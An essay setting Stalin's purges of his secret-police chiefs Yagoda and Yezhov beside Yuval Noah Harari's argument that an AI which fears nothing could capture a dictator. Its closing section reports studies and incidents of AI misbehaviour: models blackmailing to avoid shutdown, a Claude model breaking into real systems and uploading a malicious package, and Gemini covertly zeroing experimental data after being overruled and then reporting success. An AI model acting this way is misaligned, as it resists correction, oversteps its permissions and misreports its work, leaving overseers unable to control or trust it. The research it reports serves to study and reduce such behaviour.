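# Stalin's purges of his secret-police chiefs and Harari's dictator's dilemma over AI

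## What does Harari say AI would do to dictators?

In *Nexus* (2024), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari describes the dilemma facing a dictator who hands the work of ruling to artificial intelligence. He argues that dictators have usually had more to fear from their own officials than from their people, and have kept those officials in line by terror. Joseph Stalin had two successive heads of his secret police shot, Genrikh Yagoda in 1938 and Nikolai Yezhov in 1940. An AI that did their work would not fear being shot, and a ruler who came to rely on it might find that it had become the real power in the state.

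Harari sorts political systems by how information moves through them. In a dictatorship, it flows to one hub, which makes the important decisions and which everybody must treat as infallible. In a democracy, most information never passes through a government office. Dictatorships have only weak self-correcting mechanisms, Harari's term for institutions, such as free courts or a free press, that find and repair errors. Dictators weaken these on purpose because a court that worked well would be a second centre of power.

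Not every dictatorship is totalitarian. An ordinary autocrat is not bound by law, but he is limited by distance and lack of information. Nero could arrange his mother's murder, but with about 10,000 administrators for the whole Roman Empire, he had no way of knowing what a mule driver in Pompeii said about him. A totalitarian ruler tries to control what everyone does and says, which requires tools such as telephones, telegraphs and card catalogues. Stalin had these, as well as the NKVD, the interior ministry that included the secret police, with 270,000 agents in 1937, by Harari's figures, and millions of informers. The government, Communist Party and secret police all watched one another. The book credits this arrangement with ending an old weakness of autocracy, since no Soviet provincial governor or front commander ever rebelled against Moscow.

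Political scientists already used the phrase "dictator's dilemma" for a different problem. In the economist Ronald Wintrobe's sense, a feared ruler cannot find out who is truly loyal, because fear makes people hide what they think. Harari describes a similar problem in chapter 5 of *Nexus*, where he retells an episode from Jaroslav Hašek's novel about the good soldier Švejk. The Austrian authorities order police stations to grade the population's loyalty every day on a twelve-step scale, and every station always reports the top grade. Harari's own dilemma concerns an AI informant, which the ruler cannot discipline in the usual way because it has no fear.

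### The argument of chapter 10

The argument sits in a chapter with the title "Totalitarianism: All Power to the Algorithms?". Harari tells it through examples and does not number its steps. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. The main threat to an autocrat comes from subordinates.
2. Rulers hold their subordinates by terror and purges.
3. A ruler cannot terrorize or purge an AI as he can a person.
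4. A ruler who routes information and decisions through an AI comes to depend on it.
5. Humans with enough authority to supervise the AI would limit the ruler too.

If all this holds, the ruler has two options. He can trust the AI and escape the control of his human subordinates, but he might become its puppet. Or he can set up a human institution to supervise the AI, but he might then have to share power with that institution. Harari calls this scenario a possibility rather than a prophecy.

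Most of the historical examples behind dictators' fear of subordinates are Roman. Generals, officials, bodyguards and relatives killed or deposed dozens of emperors, and in the year and a half after Nero's fall, three more men lost the throne to rivals from inside the system. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier. But the same book names Louis XVI, Nicolae Ceauşescu and Hosni Mubarak as rulers brought down by revolutions. The claim that subordinates are the greater threat is therefore about what usually happens, and it looks stronger for Rome than for the last fifty years.

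Harari writes, "The foundation of every despotic information network is terror." He also says that a skilful dictator plays officials off against each other so that the channels of information meet only in the dictator, and that "Stalin's purges were all about that." A purge thus keeps the surviving officials afraid and prevents any one of them from collecting all the reports. An AI that gathers and analyses everything is designed to collect them all.

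Harari concedes that a government could block or delete a troublesome chatbot and try to punish the people who made it, but the secret police could not torture the chatbot or threaten its family. A ruler can therefore still remove an AI, but deleting one program does not frighten the others the way shooting one general frightened the rest under Stalin. Harari makes the point about fear when discussing chatbots that post on the Russian internet. A few pages later, when he turns to an AI that takes control of the state, he relies on its control of information and the difficulty of seeing how it reaches its conclusions, and he does not mention its lack of fear again. It is reasonable to join the two passages into one argument, but that argument is a reconstruction.

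He illustrates dependence with a thought experiment that he calls outlandish. In 2050 the Surveillance & Security Algorithm wakes the Great Leader at four in the morning. It reports that the defence minister is about to have him killed, and it asks for permission to strike first. Explaining the evidence would take a couple of weeks, and the assassins will arrive within the hour. The Leader may die if he distrusts the algorithm, but if he trusts it, he lets it decide which ministers live. The algorithm at first seems to solve Wintrobe's dilemma, because it has heard what the minister said to the hit squad after professing loyalty to the Leader. However, the Leader cannot check what it heard. Harari makes the choice especially hard by giving him one system, one hour and no second opinion. In the chapter he never considers a ruler who sets rival AIs to watch one another, as Stalin set officials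 to watch officials.

The claim about supervisors gets the least support, a single clause in chapter 10. The reason for it has to come from the earlier account of courts and parliaments, which is that a body able to tell the ruler his machine is wrong can also tell him that he is wrong. Terrorizing the supervisors would presumably not help the ruler, because they would then behave like Hašek's police sergeants and report that the machine was sound whether or not it was. Harari does not spell this out, but without some such step the ruler could easily escape the dilemma.

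### Dissident chatbots, captured rulers and stronger states

In the chapter, Harari describes two separate problems for dictators. The first is AI output that the regime forbids. Foreigners or dissidents might fill Russian cyberspace with bots that joke about Vladimir Putin or bring up war crimes in Ukraine. Worse for the regime, its own authorised bots might drift into dissent by spotting patterns in what they read. Harari calls this the alignment problem, "Russian-style". Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, in new situations as well as familiar ones.

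Harari's best example is the Russian constitution, which guarantees free speech and prohibits censorship. Russians know not to take these promises literally, and fear keeps them from pointing out that the state breaks them. A chatbot instructed to uphold Russian law and values might compare the text with what happens online and start criticising the government for violating a core Russian value. Engineers would have to find a way to make it respect the constitution without believing what it says. Whenever policy changed, they would also have to make it forget that the old position had been official. Democracies also have chatbots that say unwelcome things, but Harari thinks they can tolerate this more easily because they forbid fewer subjects.

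The other danger is what Harari calls algorithmic takeover, in which an AI gains real control of a state through the information and decisions that people entrust to it, without a robot revolt. A security system could take over this way without ever producing a disloyal word, and a chatbot that insults the president may have no power at all. Harari's human example is Sejanus, the guard commander who controlled what information reached the emperor Tiberius. In 2024 Harari thought no existing AI could manipulate a regime on that scale, and he considered over-trust the nearer danger. He suspects that people who have had to believe in an infallible leader are ready to believe in an infallible computer. If the algorithm behind a social credit system, which scores citizens on their behaviour, began to label members of the ruling party as enemies of the people, nobody would have the standing to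 correct it.

The chapter opens with the opposite case, that machine learning "may be exactly what the Stalins of the world have been waiting for". Twentieth-century dictatorships drew more information to the centre than the people there could process, which led to serious mistakes. More data tends to overwhelm officials but to improve an AI. Harari gives the example of Google, which had 91.5 percent of the world search market in 2023, partly because billions of users' searches had improved its algorithms. Similarly, a company looking for links between genes and disease would do better with the records of 1.4 billion Chinese under lax privacy rules than with those of 5 million New Zealanders under strict ones. AI could also make surveillance so complete that resistance becomes almost impossible.

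These examples show that large stores of data are useful, but not that a dictator would be well informed. Unlike search queries and genomes, reports from frightened officials contain flattery, as the book explains at length, and an AI that learned from such reports would start from the same lies. Still, the optimistic half of the chapter is consistent with the warning, because AI could strengthen the centre of a dictatorship against everyone outside it without settling who, or what, controls the centre. A ruler does not escape the dilemma by leaving AI alone, because that would mean giving up a gain in efficiency that twentieth-century dictators lacked.

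### Where Yagoda and Yezhov appear in the book

Harari gives Yagoda and Yezhov two sentences in chapter 5, in a passage on how Stalin's security apparatus purged its own members. The passage does not mention AI. Harari writes that Yagoda "was executed in 1938 and replaced by Nikolai Yezhov", which suggests that Yezhov took over after the execution, but Stalin had given Yezhov the post in September 1936. Harari finds the fate of the next rank down more telling. Of the thirty-nine men who held the equivalent of a general's rank in the NKVD in 1935, the regime had arrested and shot thirty-five by 1941.

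Chapter 10 mentions Stalin's purges in the sentence about playing subordinates against each other and in a passage on rewriting the past, which describes how the regime erased prominent victims such as Nikolai Bukharin from books and photographs. It names neither police chief. The idea of AI as a Yezhov whom Stalin could not have shot is therefore a reconstruction from two separate chapters, though it has decent support in the text. Chapter 10 refers back to chapter 5 for the danger from subordinates, and chapter 5 explains the strength of the secret police in terms that apply easily to AI. The NKVD could never have beaten the Red Army in battle, but it could arrest the army's commanders because it had "command of information" and knew about them before they knew about it. An AI that read every report and heard every call would have the same advantage over both the ruler's ministers and the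 ruler.

### How the view changed between 2018 and 2026

Six years before the book, Harari had taken nearly the opposite position on whether AI would obey. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Harari (2018) told readers to fear AI because it will "probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He treated rebellion as science fiction about conscious machines, and saw no particular reason to think that computers would become conscious. He feared that AI would be a tool that helped the powerful consolidate their power. He imagined a future North Korea in which citizens wear bracelets that measure their blood pressure while they look at a portrait of Kim Jong Un.

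Harari had raised the idea of an algorithmic takeover by the summer of 2020. He discussed it with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, in *To Be or not to Be Hacked*, a public conversation on 30 June that Puja Ohlhaver moderated (Harari, Tang and Ohlhaver, 2020). Much of what he said continued the essay. In the transcript that Barmé (2020) published in *Viral Alarm*, Harari points out that even Stalin's Russia had too few agents to follow everybody and nobody to read all the reports, and that sensors and machine learning remove both limits. But he also told Tang that an algorithmic takeover was much more likely than a robot rebellion and would come more easily in an authoritarian regime. He thought the only thing missing was for the people at the top to develop "enough trust in the algorithm".

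*Nexus* keeps both ideas but drops the 2018 essay's assumption that had separated them, that an AI without consciousness would be obedient. Harari now writes that an algorithm can accumulate power or manipulate people without being conscious. His evidence is modest. The language model GPT-4 lied to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, which is a long way from running a secret police. But that one case shows that a system without feelings can deceive a person in pursuit of a task, so a lack of consciousness does not guarantee obedience.

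In a later interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari repeats that an AI would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual" to take over an authoritarian state. But when the interviewer asks for his biggest fears, he describes AI making dictators stronger. Ceauşescu's Securitate, the Romanian secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers and still could not keep track of everyone all the time. A future Ceauşescu would not need those agents and informers. Iran already uses facial recognition to catch women who drive without a hijab, and may confiscate their cars.

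By October 2026 Harari's emphasis had shifted again. In a London conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa, published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that AIs "are agents, not tools", whereas his 2018 essay had called AI a tool and a weapon. He added that there is no example in history or evolution of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. He was speaking of humanity in general, but his claim implies a worse position for dictators than *Nexus* described. Human supervisors would also be less intelligent than such an AI, so a ruler who agreed to share power with them might still lose control of the AI.

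Taken literally, the remark is too strong, since rulers have often commanded people cleverer than themselves. Harari himself told Spotmedia that experts in physics and chemistry mostly take their orders from leaders whose expertise is in mythology. He would presumably answer that he means a much larger gap in intelligence, since in London he used the comparison of humans and chickens. But abler men obeyed Stalin partly because he could have them shot.

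## Why did Stalin execute the heads of his secret police?

A ruler who wants to shoot his secret police chief has a practical problem, because the chief commands the men who make the arrests. Stalin dealt with this by moving slowly, so that by the end neither Yagoda nor Yezhov had anyone left to command. He had Yagoda arrested six months after dismissing him, and Yezhov a full year after what was probably the first move against him.

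### How Yagoda and Yezhov fell

Yagoda's trouble began almost two years before he lost his post. After an assassin killed the Leningrad party leader Sergei Kirov in December 1934, Stalin put Yezhov, a party official who had never served in the secret police, in charge of the investigation and told a reluctant Yagoda to cooperate. *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (Jansen and Petrov, 2002), a biography of Yezhov that draws on classified Soviet archives, describes him from then on as Stalin's representative over the NKVD. Yezhov cultivated officers who disliked Yagoda. In 1936 one of them, the NKVD chief in Voronezh, told him that the NKVD's leadership was dragging out cases against followers of Leon Trotsky, Stalin's exiled rival. Yezhov passed the complaint on to Stalin.

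On 25 September 1936 Stalin telegraphed the Politburo, the party's top committee, from his holiday house in Sochi. He wrote that Yagoda had proved incapable of exposing the Trotskyists and that the police were four years behind. The next day the Politburo put Yezhov in charge of the NKVD and made Yagoda minister of communications. Yagoda thought this was a misunderstanding and went straight to Sochi. Karl Pauker, who headed the leaders' bodyguard and had been Yagoda's subordinate until a few days before, would not let him into the house.

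Yezhov brought in his own people, and in March 1937 he told a meeting of state security officers that Yagoda, their former chief, was a traitor. More arrests inside the NKVD followed, including Yagoda's on 29 March and Pauker's less than three weeks later. In March 1938 Yagoda stood trial beside Bukharin in the last of the three major Moscow show trials. Yezhov had promised to spare the defendants if they behaved well in court, but he broke the promise. One of his officers later testified that Yezhov attended Yagoda's execution and had him beaten first.

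Yezhov was by then running the Great Terror, in which the police arrested more than 1.5 million people and shot nearly 700,000. His own decline began on 8 April 1938, when Stalin gave him a second ministry, water transport. This looked like a promotion, but it left him less time for the NKVD. In August Stalin arranged to move Yezhov's first deputy, Mikhail Frinovsky, to the navy. He refused the replacement Yezhov wanted and on 22 August appointed Lavrenty Beria, the party leader in Georgia. Beria and Yezhov had been friends until Yezhov began looking into accusations against Beria. Jansen and Petrov suspect that Stalin chose Beria partly because two enemies were unlikely to plot together.

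Beria secured a rule that key NKVD documents were valid only with his signature next to Yezhov's. During the autumn he arrested Yezhov's associates one after another. On 13 November the NKVD chief in Ivanovo, who had just been to see Beria, sent Stalin a complaint about Yezhov's choice of staff. Six days later Stalin and his colleagues attacked Yezhov over it for five hours, until four in the morning. Yezhov resigned on 23 November, and Beria formally replaced him two days later. Yezhov stayed on as minister of water transport, drinking heavily, until his arrest on 10 April 1939. A military court tried him inside a prison on 2 February 1940, and he was shot that night.

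### What Stalin needed in order to do it

Stalin first had Yezhov oversee Yagoda, then gave him Yagoda's job directly, whereas Beria started as Yezhov's subordinate and rose to replace him. In both cases, the outgoing chief first moved to a civilian ministry, then his protégés were imprisoned, and then the police arrested him.

To replace an NKVD chief, Stalin needed another man who could run the organization, and there were few. He wanted a member of the party's Central Committee with serious police experience, and Jansen and Petrov can identify only one suitable candidate besides Beria.

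Stalin also needed information that his police chief wanted to keep from him. Khlevniuk (2015), in his biography *Stalin*, counts fifteen thousand special reports on arrests and police operations that reached Stalin between January 1937 and August 1938, and about twenty-five documents from Yezhov on a typical day. But most of this came through Yezhov, who was holding things back. Yezhov kept a private archive of compromising material on police officers and party leaders, including Beria, and had not told Stalin about all of it. Beria got hold of the inventory, which is how Stalin learned that Yezhov was destroying some of these papers.

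Stalin also heard about the NKVD's conduct from people other than Yezhov. The novelist Mikhail Sholokhov complained to him that local NKVD officers were fabricating a case against him, and on 31 October 1938 Stalin questioned the officers in his office with Yezhov present. One of them said that Yezhov had approved the orders, which Yezhov denied.

None of this would have helped if the staff had stayed loyal to the old chief. Pauker's refusal at the door in Sochi suggests how quickly that loyalty ended. Two years later, according to an arrested acquaintance of Yezhov's, a very drunk Yezhov ordered Izrail Dagin, the head of the NKVD's guard department, to replace Beria's men in the Kremlin with reliable ones. Dagin agreed, but Beria already controlled those postings, and within days Dagin was in prison. Officers presumably followed the new chief partly out of fear and partly out of ambition,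 since every arrest above them opened a post.

### How many officers went with them

Jansen and Petrov give the following figures for arrests inside the NKVD.

| Period | Who was purging | Group counted | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1936 to mid-August 1938 | Yezhov | State security officers | 2,273 |
| September to December 1938 | Beria, at first as deputy | Leading NKVD officials | 332 |
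| 1939 | Beria | NKVD officials, including 937 state security officers | 1,364 |

The rows count different groups, so they do not show which man purged more heavily. Yezhov told his judges that he had purged 14,000 secret policemen and that his guilt was in purging so few. That figure is far higher than the number of arrests, so he may have been including dismissals, or boasting.

A better comparison comes from an article by one of the two biographers, *Les transformations du personnel des organes de sécurité soviétiques, 1922-1953* (Petrov 2001). It follows the 322 people who held the top NKVD posts at some point between July 1934 and September 1938. The police arrested 241 of them, about three-quarters, including 71 in all of 1937 and 73 in the last four months of 1938, after Beria arrived. The risk was much smaller in the lower ranks. State security had almost 24,000 employees outside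 its headquarters in March 1937, so Yezhov's 2,273 arrests were roughly a tenth of the staff.

In September 1938, fifty-eight of the top officials had been in the secret police since 1920 or earlier. By the following July only eight such veterans remained in the leadership, and sixty-seven of its 153 members had joined in 1938 or 1939. Many of these newcomers came from party jobs and had about a month of training. Petrov finds that most of them went on to good careers, but that some could not do the work and were replaced in 1940 by experienced policemen with less schooling.

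### Was either man a threat to Stalin?

The official reason for both executions was conspiracy. In Yagoda's case, the evidence of conspiracy is worthless. Jansen and Petrov found that interrogators had at first uncovered only "anti-Soviet conversations" among policemen. Stalin wanted a real conspirator, so the interrogators attributed plans for a coup to Yagoda and his circle. Yagoda also confessed to having Yezhov's office sprayed with mercury. A review in the 1980s concluded that Yezhov had staged the affair himself, with the help of an officer who rubbed mercury into the furniture.

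Yezhov is a slightly harder case. Under interrogation he confessed to planning a putsch for 7 November 1938, with bombs in Red Square, and several associates confirmed it. At his trial he withdrew the confession, saying his interrogators had tortured him into it. Jansen and Petrov think there was nothing behind it except the drunken talk of an embittered man, and Beria's own investigators hardly looked into it. But the search after his arrest found old tsarist police letters about the hunt for "Koba", Stalin's name in the revolutionary underground. Yezhov may have been gathering material to use against Stalin, or he may have wanted the letters for an exhibition, since he had helped set up the Lenin Museum.

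Anything suspicious that Yezhov did against Stalin dates from the summer of 1938 or later, when Stalin was already taking the NKVD away from him. Historians have found no case before then in which he went beyond what Stalin wanted. If Yezhov ever became dangerous, it was probably because Stalin had started to remove him.

Historians have not seen everything, so some caution is in order. David-Fox (2023), in *Into and Beyond the Stalinist Model of Secret Policing*, calls the secret police the branch of Soviet power "that we know by far the least about". But a real plot by either man would have helped his prosecutors, and they had every chance to document one.

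### Other explanations

Khlevniuk calls Yezhov Stalin's "senior scapegoat", killed so that Stalin could remain above suspicion. Consistent with this, on 17 November 1938 the Politburo stopped the mass arrests and blamed their "distortions" on enemies inside the NKVD. Jansen and Petrov object that a scapegoat has to be blamed in public. *Pravda* gave the change of minister six lines at the bottom of the back page. The newspapers never reported Yezhov's trial or execution, and the prosecutors did not charge him with arresting innocent people on a large scale.

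Khlevniuk accepts that Stalin did it quietly and thinks he was reluctant to draw attention to how the Terror had worked. Perhaps the intended audience was party and NKVD officials rather than the public. Stalin wrote to the regional party secretaries about the change, and NKVD officers heard the new resolution at special conferences. These officials had to know that the policy had changed and that somebody below Stalin was to blame. However, scapegoating does not explain Yagoda's dismissal, because Stalin complained that Yagoda had found too few enemies.

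Dissatisfaction with results explains that dismissal better, and it partly explains what happened to Yezhov. By the summer of 1938 the prisons were overcrowded, cases were taking too long and two senior officers had fled abroad. Stalin later told the aircraft designer Alexander Yakovlev that Yezhov had ruined many innocent people and that anyone who sent for him would find him dead drunk in bed. Yezhov did drink heavily, but Stalin had approved the arrests.

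The strongest explanation for the arrest of hundreds of subordinates seems to be Petrov's, that Stalin wanted to break up the "clans" that formed around a police chief. Poor results would explain a dismissal, but hardly arrests on that scale. Yezhov certainly had a clan. He once said at a banquet that he wanted officers to become a "closed sect that will unconditionally fulfill my orders", and in 1938 he was moving his men into regional party posts, with Stalin's consent. Stalin then let Beria bring his own clan from Georgia, so he evidently accepted such followings and seems to have objected only when they had been in office too long.

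### The general who fled to Japan

By 1938 senior NKVD officers had seen the method often enough to recognise when it was being used on them. Genrikh Lyushkov, the NKVD chief in the Soviet Far East, was a protégé of Yezhov. In the summer of 1937 the Georgian police sent Moscow testimony that Lyushkov had belonged to Yagoda's supposed conspiracy. Yezhov concealed the testimony and had Frinovsky question Yagoda again. Yagoda understood what they wanted and cleared Lyushkov.

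In January 1938 Lyushkov complained in Moscow that somebody was following him. In April the police arrested his deputy, and in late May Yezhov sent a telegram promoting him to headquarters. Frinovsky said after his own arrest that the telegram was a signal to Lyushkov to kill himself. On 13 June Lyushkov walked across the border into Manchuria and offered his services to the Japanese. He told them where Soviet troops in the region were stationed and how ready they were to fight. Within weeks Soviet and Japanese troops clashed at Lake Khasan.

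Khlevniuk holds Stalin responsible for Lyushkov's defection, because Lyushkov had served Stalin faithfully until he saw his own turn coming. Terror keeps a subordinate obedient as long as he thinks obeying improves his chances of survival. Lyushkov had good reason to think obeying a summons to Moscow would kill him, and he lived near a border. Alexander Orlov, the NKVD's man in Spain, vanished a month later. In November the Leningrad NKVD chief shot himself, and the Ukrainian chief left a note telling searchers to look for his body in the Dnieper, then hid for five months.

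Fear also kept information from Stalin. Yezhov delayed reporting Orlov's disappearance because he thought it would count against him. In August, before Beria arrived, Yezhov's circle rushed to execute prisoners who might have testified against them. These executions removed some of the witnesses Stalin would have needed to find out what his police had been doing.

### The chiefs Stalin did not shoot

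Leading Stalin's secret police was dangerous but did not always lead to execution. The two chiefs he executed died within two years of each other. Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, Yagoda's predecessor, led the secret police from 1926 and died in office in 1934 after years of illness. Beria ran the NKVD until the end of 1945 and outlived Stalin. Stalin's heirs arrested him in June 1953, had him shot that December, and prosecuted his network of followers. Stalin had Viktor Abakumov, who became minister of state security in 1946, arrested in 1951 but died before the case was finished. The new leaders had Abakumov shot in 1954.

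The clearest cases of a Soviet police chief turning on his leader came after Stalin's death. In 1964 Vladimir Semichastny, chairman of the KGB, the NKVD's successor, helped Leonid Brezhnev and others remove Nikita Khrushchev. In August 1991 another KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, gathered the leaders of the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in a KGB guesthouse, as David-Fox recounts. Neither man had to expect to be executed as Yezhov was. Two cases from very different times are weak evidence, but they fit Harari's premise that terror had held such men back.

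### Do dictators usually fall to insiders?

Harari's claim that subordinates are the main threat has good support outside the Soviet Union. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. That excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them fell:

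- Regime insiders removed 205, or about two-thirds. Svolik calls all of these coups, whether or not soldiers led them.
- Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.
- Assassins killed 20.
- Foreign intervention removed 16.

The same book complicates the use of Stalin as the example. Svolik separates rulers whose allies can still credibly threaten to overthrow them from "established autocrats", who have taken so much power that their allies no longer can. He counts Stalin after the purges among the established autocrats, who seldom fall to their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising ended Muammar Gaddafi's rule. On this account, Stalin had little to fear from Yezhov by 1940, although the purges had helped put him in that position.

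Svolik's count of fallen dictators also misses the threats that rulers prevent. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders respond to revolts and coups that have not happened yet, liberalising when the masses look more dangerous and concentrating power when insiders do. If so, a successful purge would appear in Svolik's figures only as a dictator who stayed in office.

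Svolik's count stops in 2008, and events since then have been more mixed. In 2011 mass revolts brought down the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. In 2024 protesters drove out Sheikh Hasina in Bangladesh, and Bashar al-Assad fled Syria as rebels advanced. But generals forced out Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe in 2017, and the head of Ali Bongo's presidential guard deposed him in Gabon in 2023. Revolts have become harder to ignore, but these cases are too few to show that they have overtaken coups as the main danger to dictators.

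The two dangers are also hard to separate. In 2019, Sudan's generals removed Omar al-Bashir only after months of protest. Svolik uses Ceauşescu as his example of a ruler whom the masses overthrew, but Ceauşescu had ordered his security forces to disperse the crowds, and he fell after the army refused to keep using force.

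## Can an AI that does not fear punishment be kept loyal?

A police chief who is good at uncovering plots is also good at judging which plots would succeed. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this problem with a mathematical model in "Dictators and their Viziers" (2011). In it, a ruler chooses a deputy, knowing that an enemy may try to bribe the deputy. An able deputy protects the ruler better, but he can also tell when the enemy is strong enough to win, so his betrayals tend to succeed. A mediocre deputy misses more enemies but is also worse at judging when to betray the ruler, so a ruler who feels weak may sensibly prefer him. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls this the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two researchers calls it a "toy model", useful for a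 rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

Fear changes the trade-off, because a deputy who expects to die if a plot fails will join fewer plots. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. Each figure is the chance that the ruler loses power in a given year, and the risks are added together for simplicity.

| Who runs the police | Risk from outside enemies | Risk from the police | Total |
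|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chief | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Able chief without fear | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| Able chief who fears execution | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| AI | 1% | x | 1% + x |

An able secret-police chief is a better choice than a weak one only if the ruler can frighten him. An AI is a better choice than the frightened able chief only if x, its chance of betraying the ruler, is below 6%. That limit is twice the frightened chief's 3% because the AI lets fewer outside enemies through. Harari's point that an AI has no fear therefore does not settle whether the ruler should choose one without a rough estimate of x.

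The dictator would have to guess x. Suppose he sees a 90% chance that the AI is nearly safe, with an x of 1%, and a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes x 60%. His average estimate of x is then 6.9%, which is too high. A rare fault can therefore matter more to him than the AI's everyday behavior.

In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes for him, so he puts more weight on loyalty than on competence. Stalin's NKVD of 1939, with its hastily trained newcomers, fits this pattern a little. Such a ruler would be very tempted by an AI he believed was both able and loyal.

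### What happens when people threaten an AI

The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that even the harshest state cannot threaten an AI agent into confession or compliance. A prison cannot meaningfully hold it, and it may be able to copy itself or move elsewhere. It lacks the loyalty, honour and readiness for sacrifice that such states also depend on. Veitch expects that "machine loyalty" will not be loyalty in human terms, and thinks AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

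If Veitch is right, a ruler cannot use terror to lower an AI's risk of betrayal, as he does with the able chief in the example, whose risk falls from 9% to 3%. But an AI's risk need not start at 9%, because much of a human chief's risk comes from ambition and worry about his own future, and a system without fear may have neither. Veitch's prediction that autonomous systems will prove "unalignable" is a separate claim that needs evidence about training.

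Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published something close to a direct test of threats in June 2025. In fictional scenarios, models from several developers faced shutdown or replacement and could prevent it by blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's May 2026 account of its attempts to fix the problem, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. The threat did affect the model's behavior, but it led to disloyalty, as it had with Lyushkov.

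Claude's behavior need not have involved anything like fear. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical version of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as AIs do in the fiction it had learned from. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

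A ruler could move against the AI without warning, as Stalin moved against Yezhov by giving him a second ministry. But an AI that reads the whole government's mail would be harder to surprise than Yezhov was.

### How well does training hold?

Without terror, a ruler has to rely on training, and the training has to work in situations it did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of test runs that tempted it to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame people for crimes. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down very similar temptations, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

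They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Although these conversations looked quite unlike the test, training on them also improved the model's results on a separate audit, which training on near-copies of the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A dictator would recognise Wintrobe's dilemma here, since training an AI to pass a loyalty test makes the test less informative.

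The training that worked best taught ethical reasoning, but a ruler would want his secret police to use a model that reasons carefully about its duty to him and hardly at all about the people it arrests. Training in personal loyalty might carry over just as well, but these experiments did not test it. The results also vary between companies. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, improved its conduct, and that the improvement lasted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in which training on documents about well-behaved AIs led to much the same scores as training on documents about badly behaved ones, on realistic tests of chat and agent work.

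Some failures have happened outside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. When the investigators reran the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, it continued attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

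Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. These figures do not estimate x, because the models were pursuing the task they had been given. The investigators found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. These findings might reassure a ruler, but excessive zeal can also cause problems, as Yezhov's eventually did for Stalin.

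The clearest recent example of something like treachery comes from a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional AI laboratory where an agent has objected to an experiment, and the project leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data that the experiment depended on with zeros, let the run finish, and reported success. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes overrode the operator openly, Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario against some of these models, including Gemini, so they warn against reading the results as a ranking.

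Two hundred runs without covert sabotage offer only limited reassurance. If the true rate were 1.5%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no sabotage in 200 runs, even treating the ten models as one. At that rate, five similar temptations a year would put x above 7%. A police AI would probably face far more than five, though most would be weaker than a scenario designed to provoke sabotage.

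When the project leader asked Gemini specific questions before releasing the result, it admitted to the zeros and later to having hidden them. Unlike Yezhov's confession to a bomb plot, Gemini's was true and made without torture. Questioning worked less well on Mythos 5, which gave inconsistent answers about the harm it might have done and admitted more when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

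### What Stalin could not do to Yezhov

Stalin could never find out what Yezhov would have done if he had thought Stalin was dying. With an AI, a ruler can run that scenario a thousand times, then change one detail and run it again. Anthropic's investigators used this method to study the break-ins, restarting the models from chosen moments with edited evidence. They also looked for further incidents by searching more of the models' past work than any Soviet leader could have reviewed of his police force's. They searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

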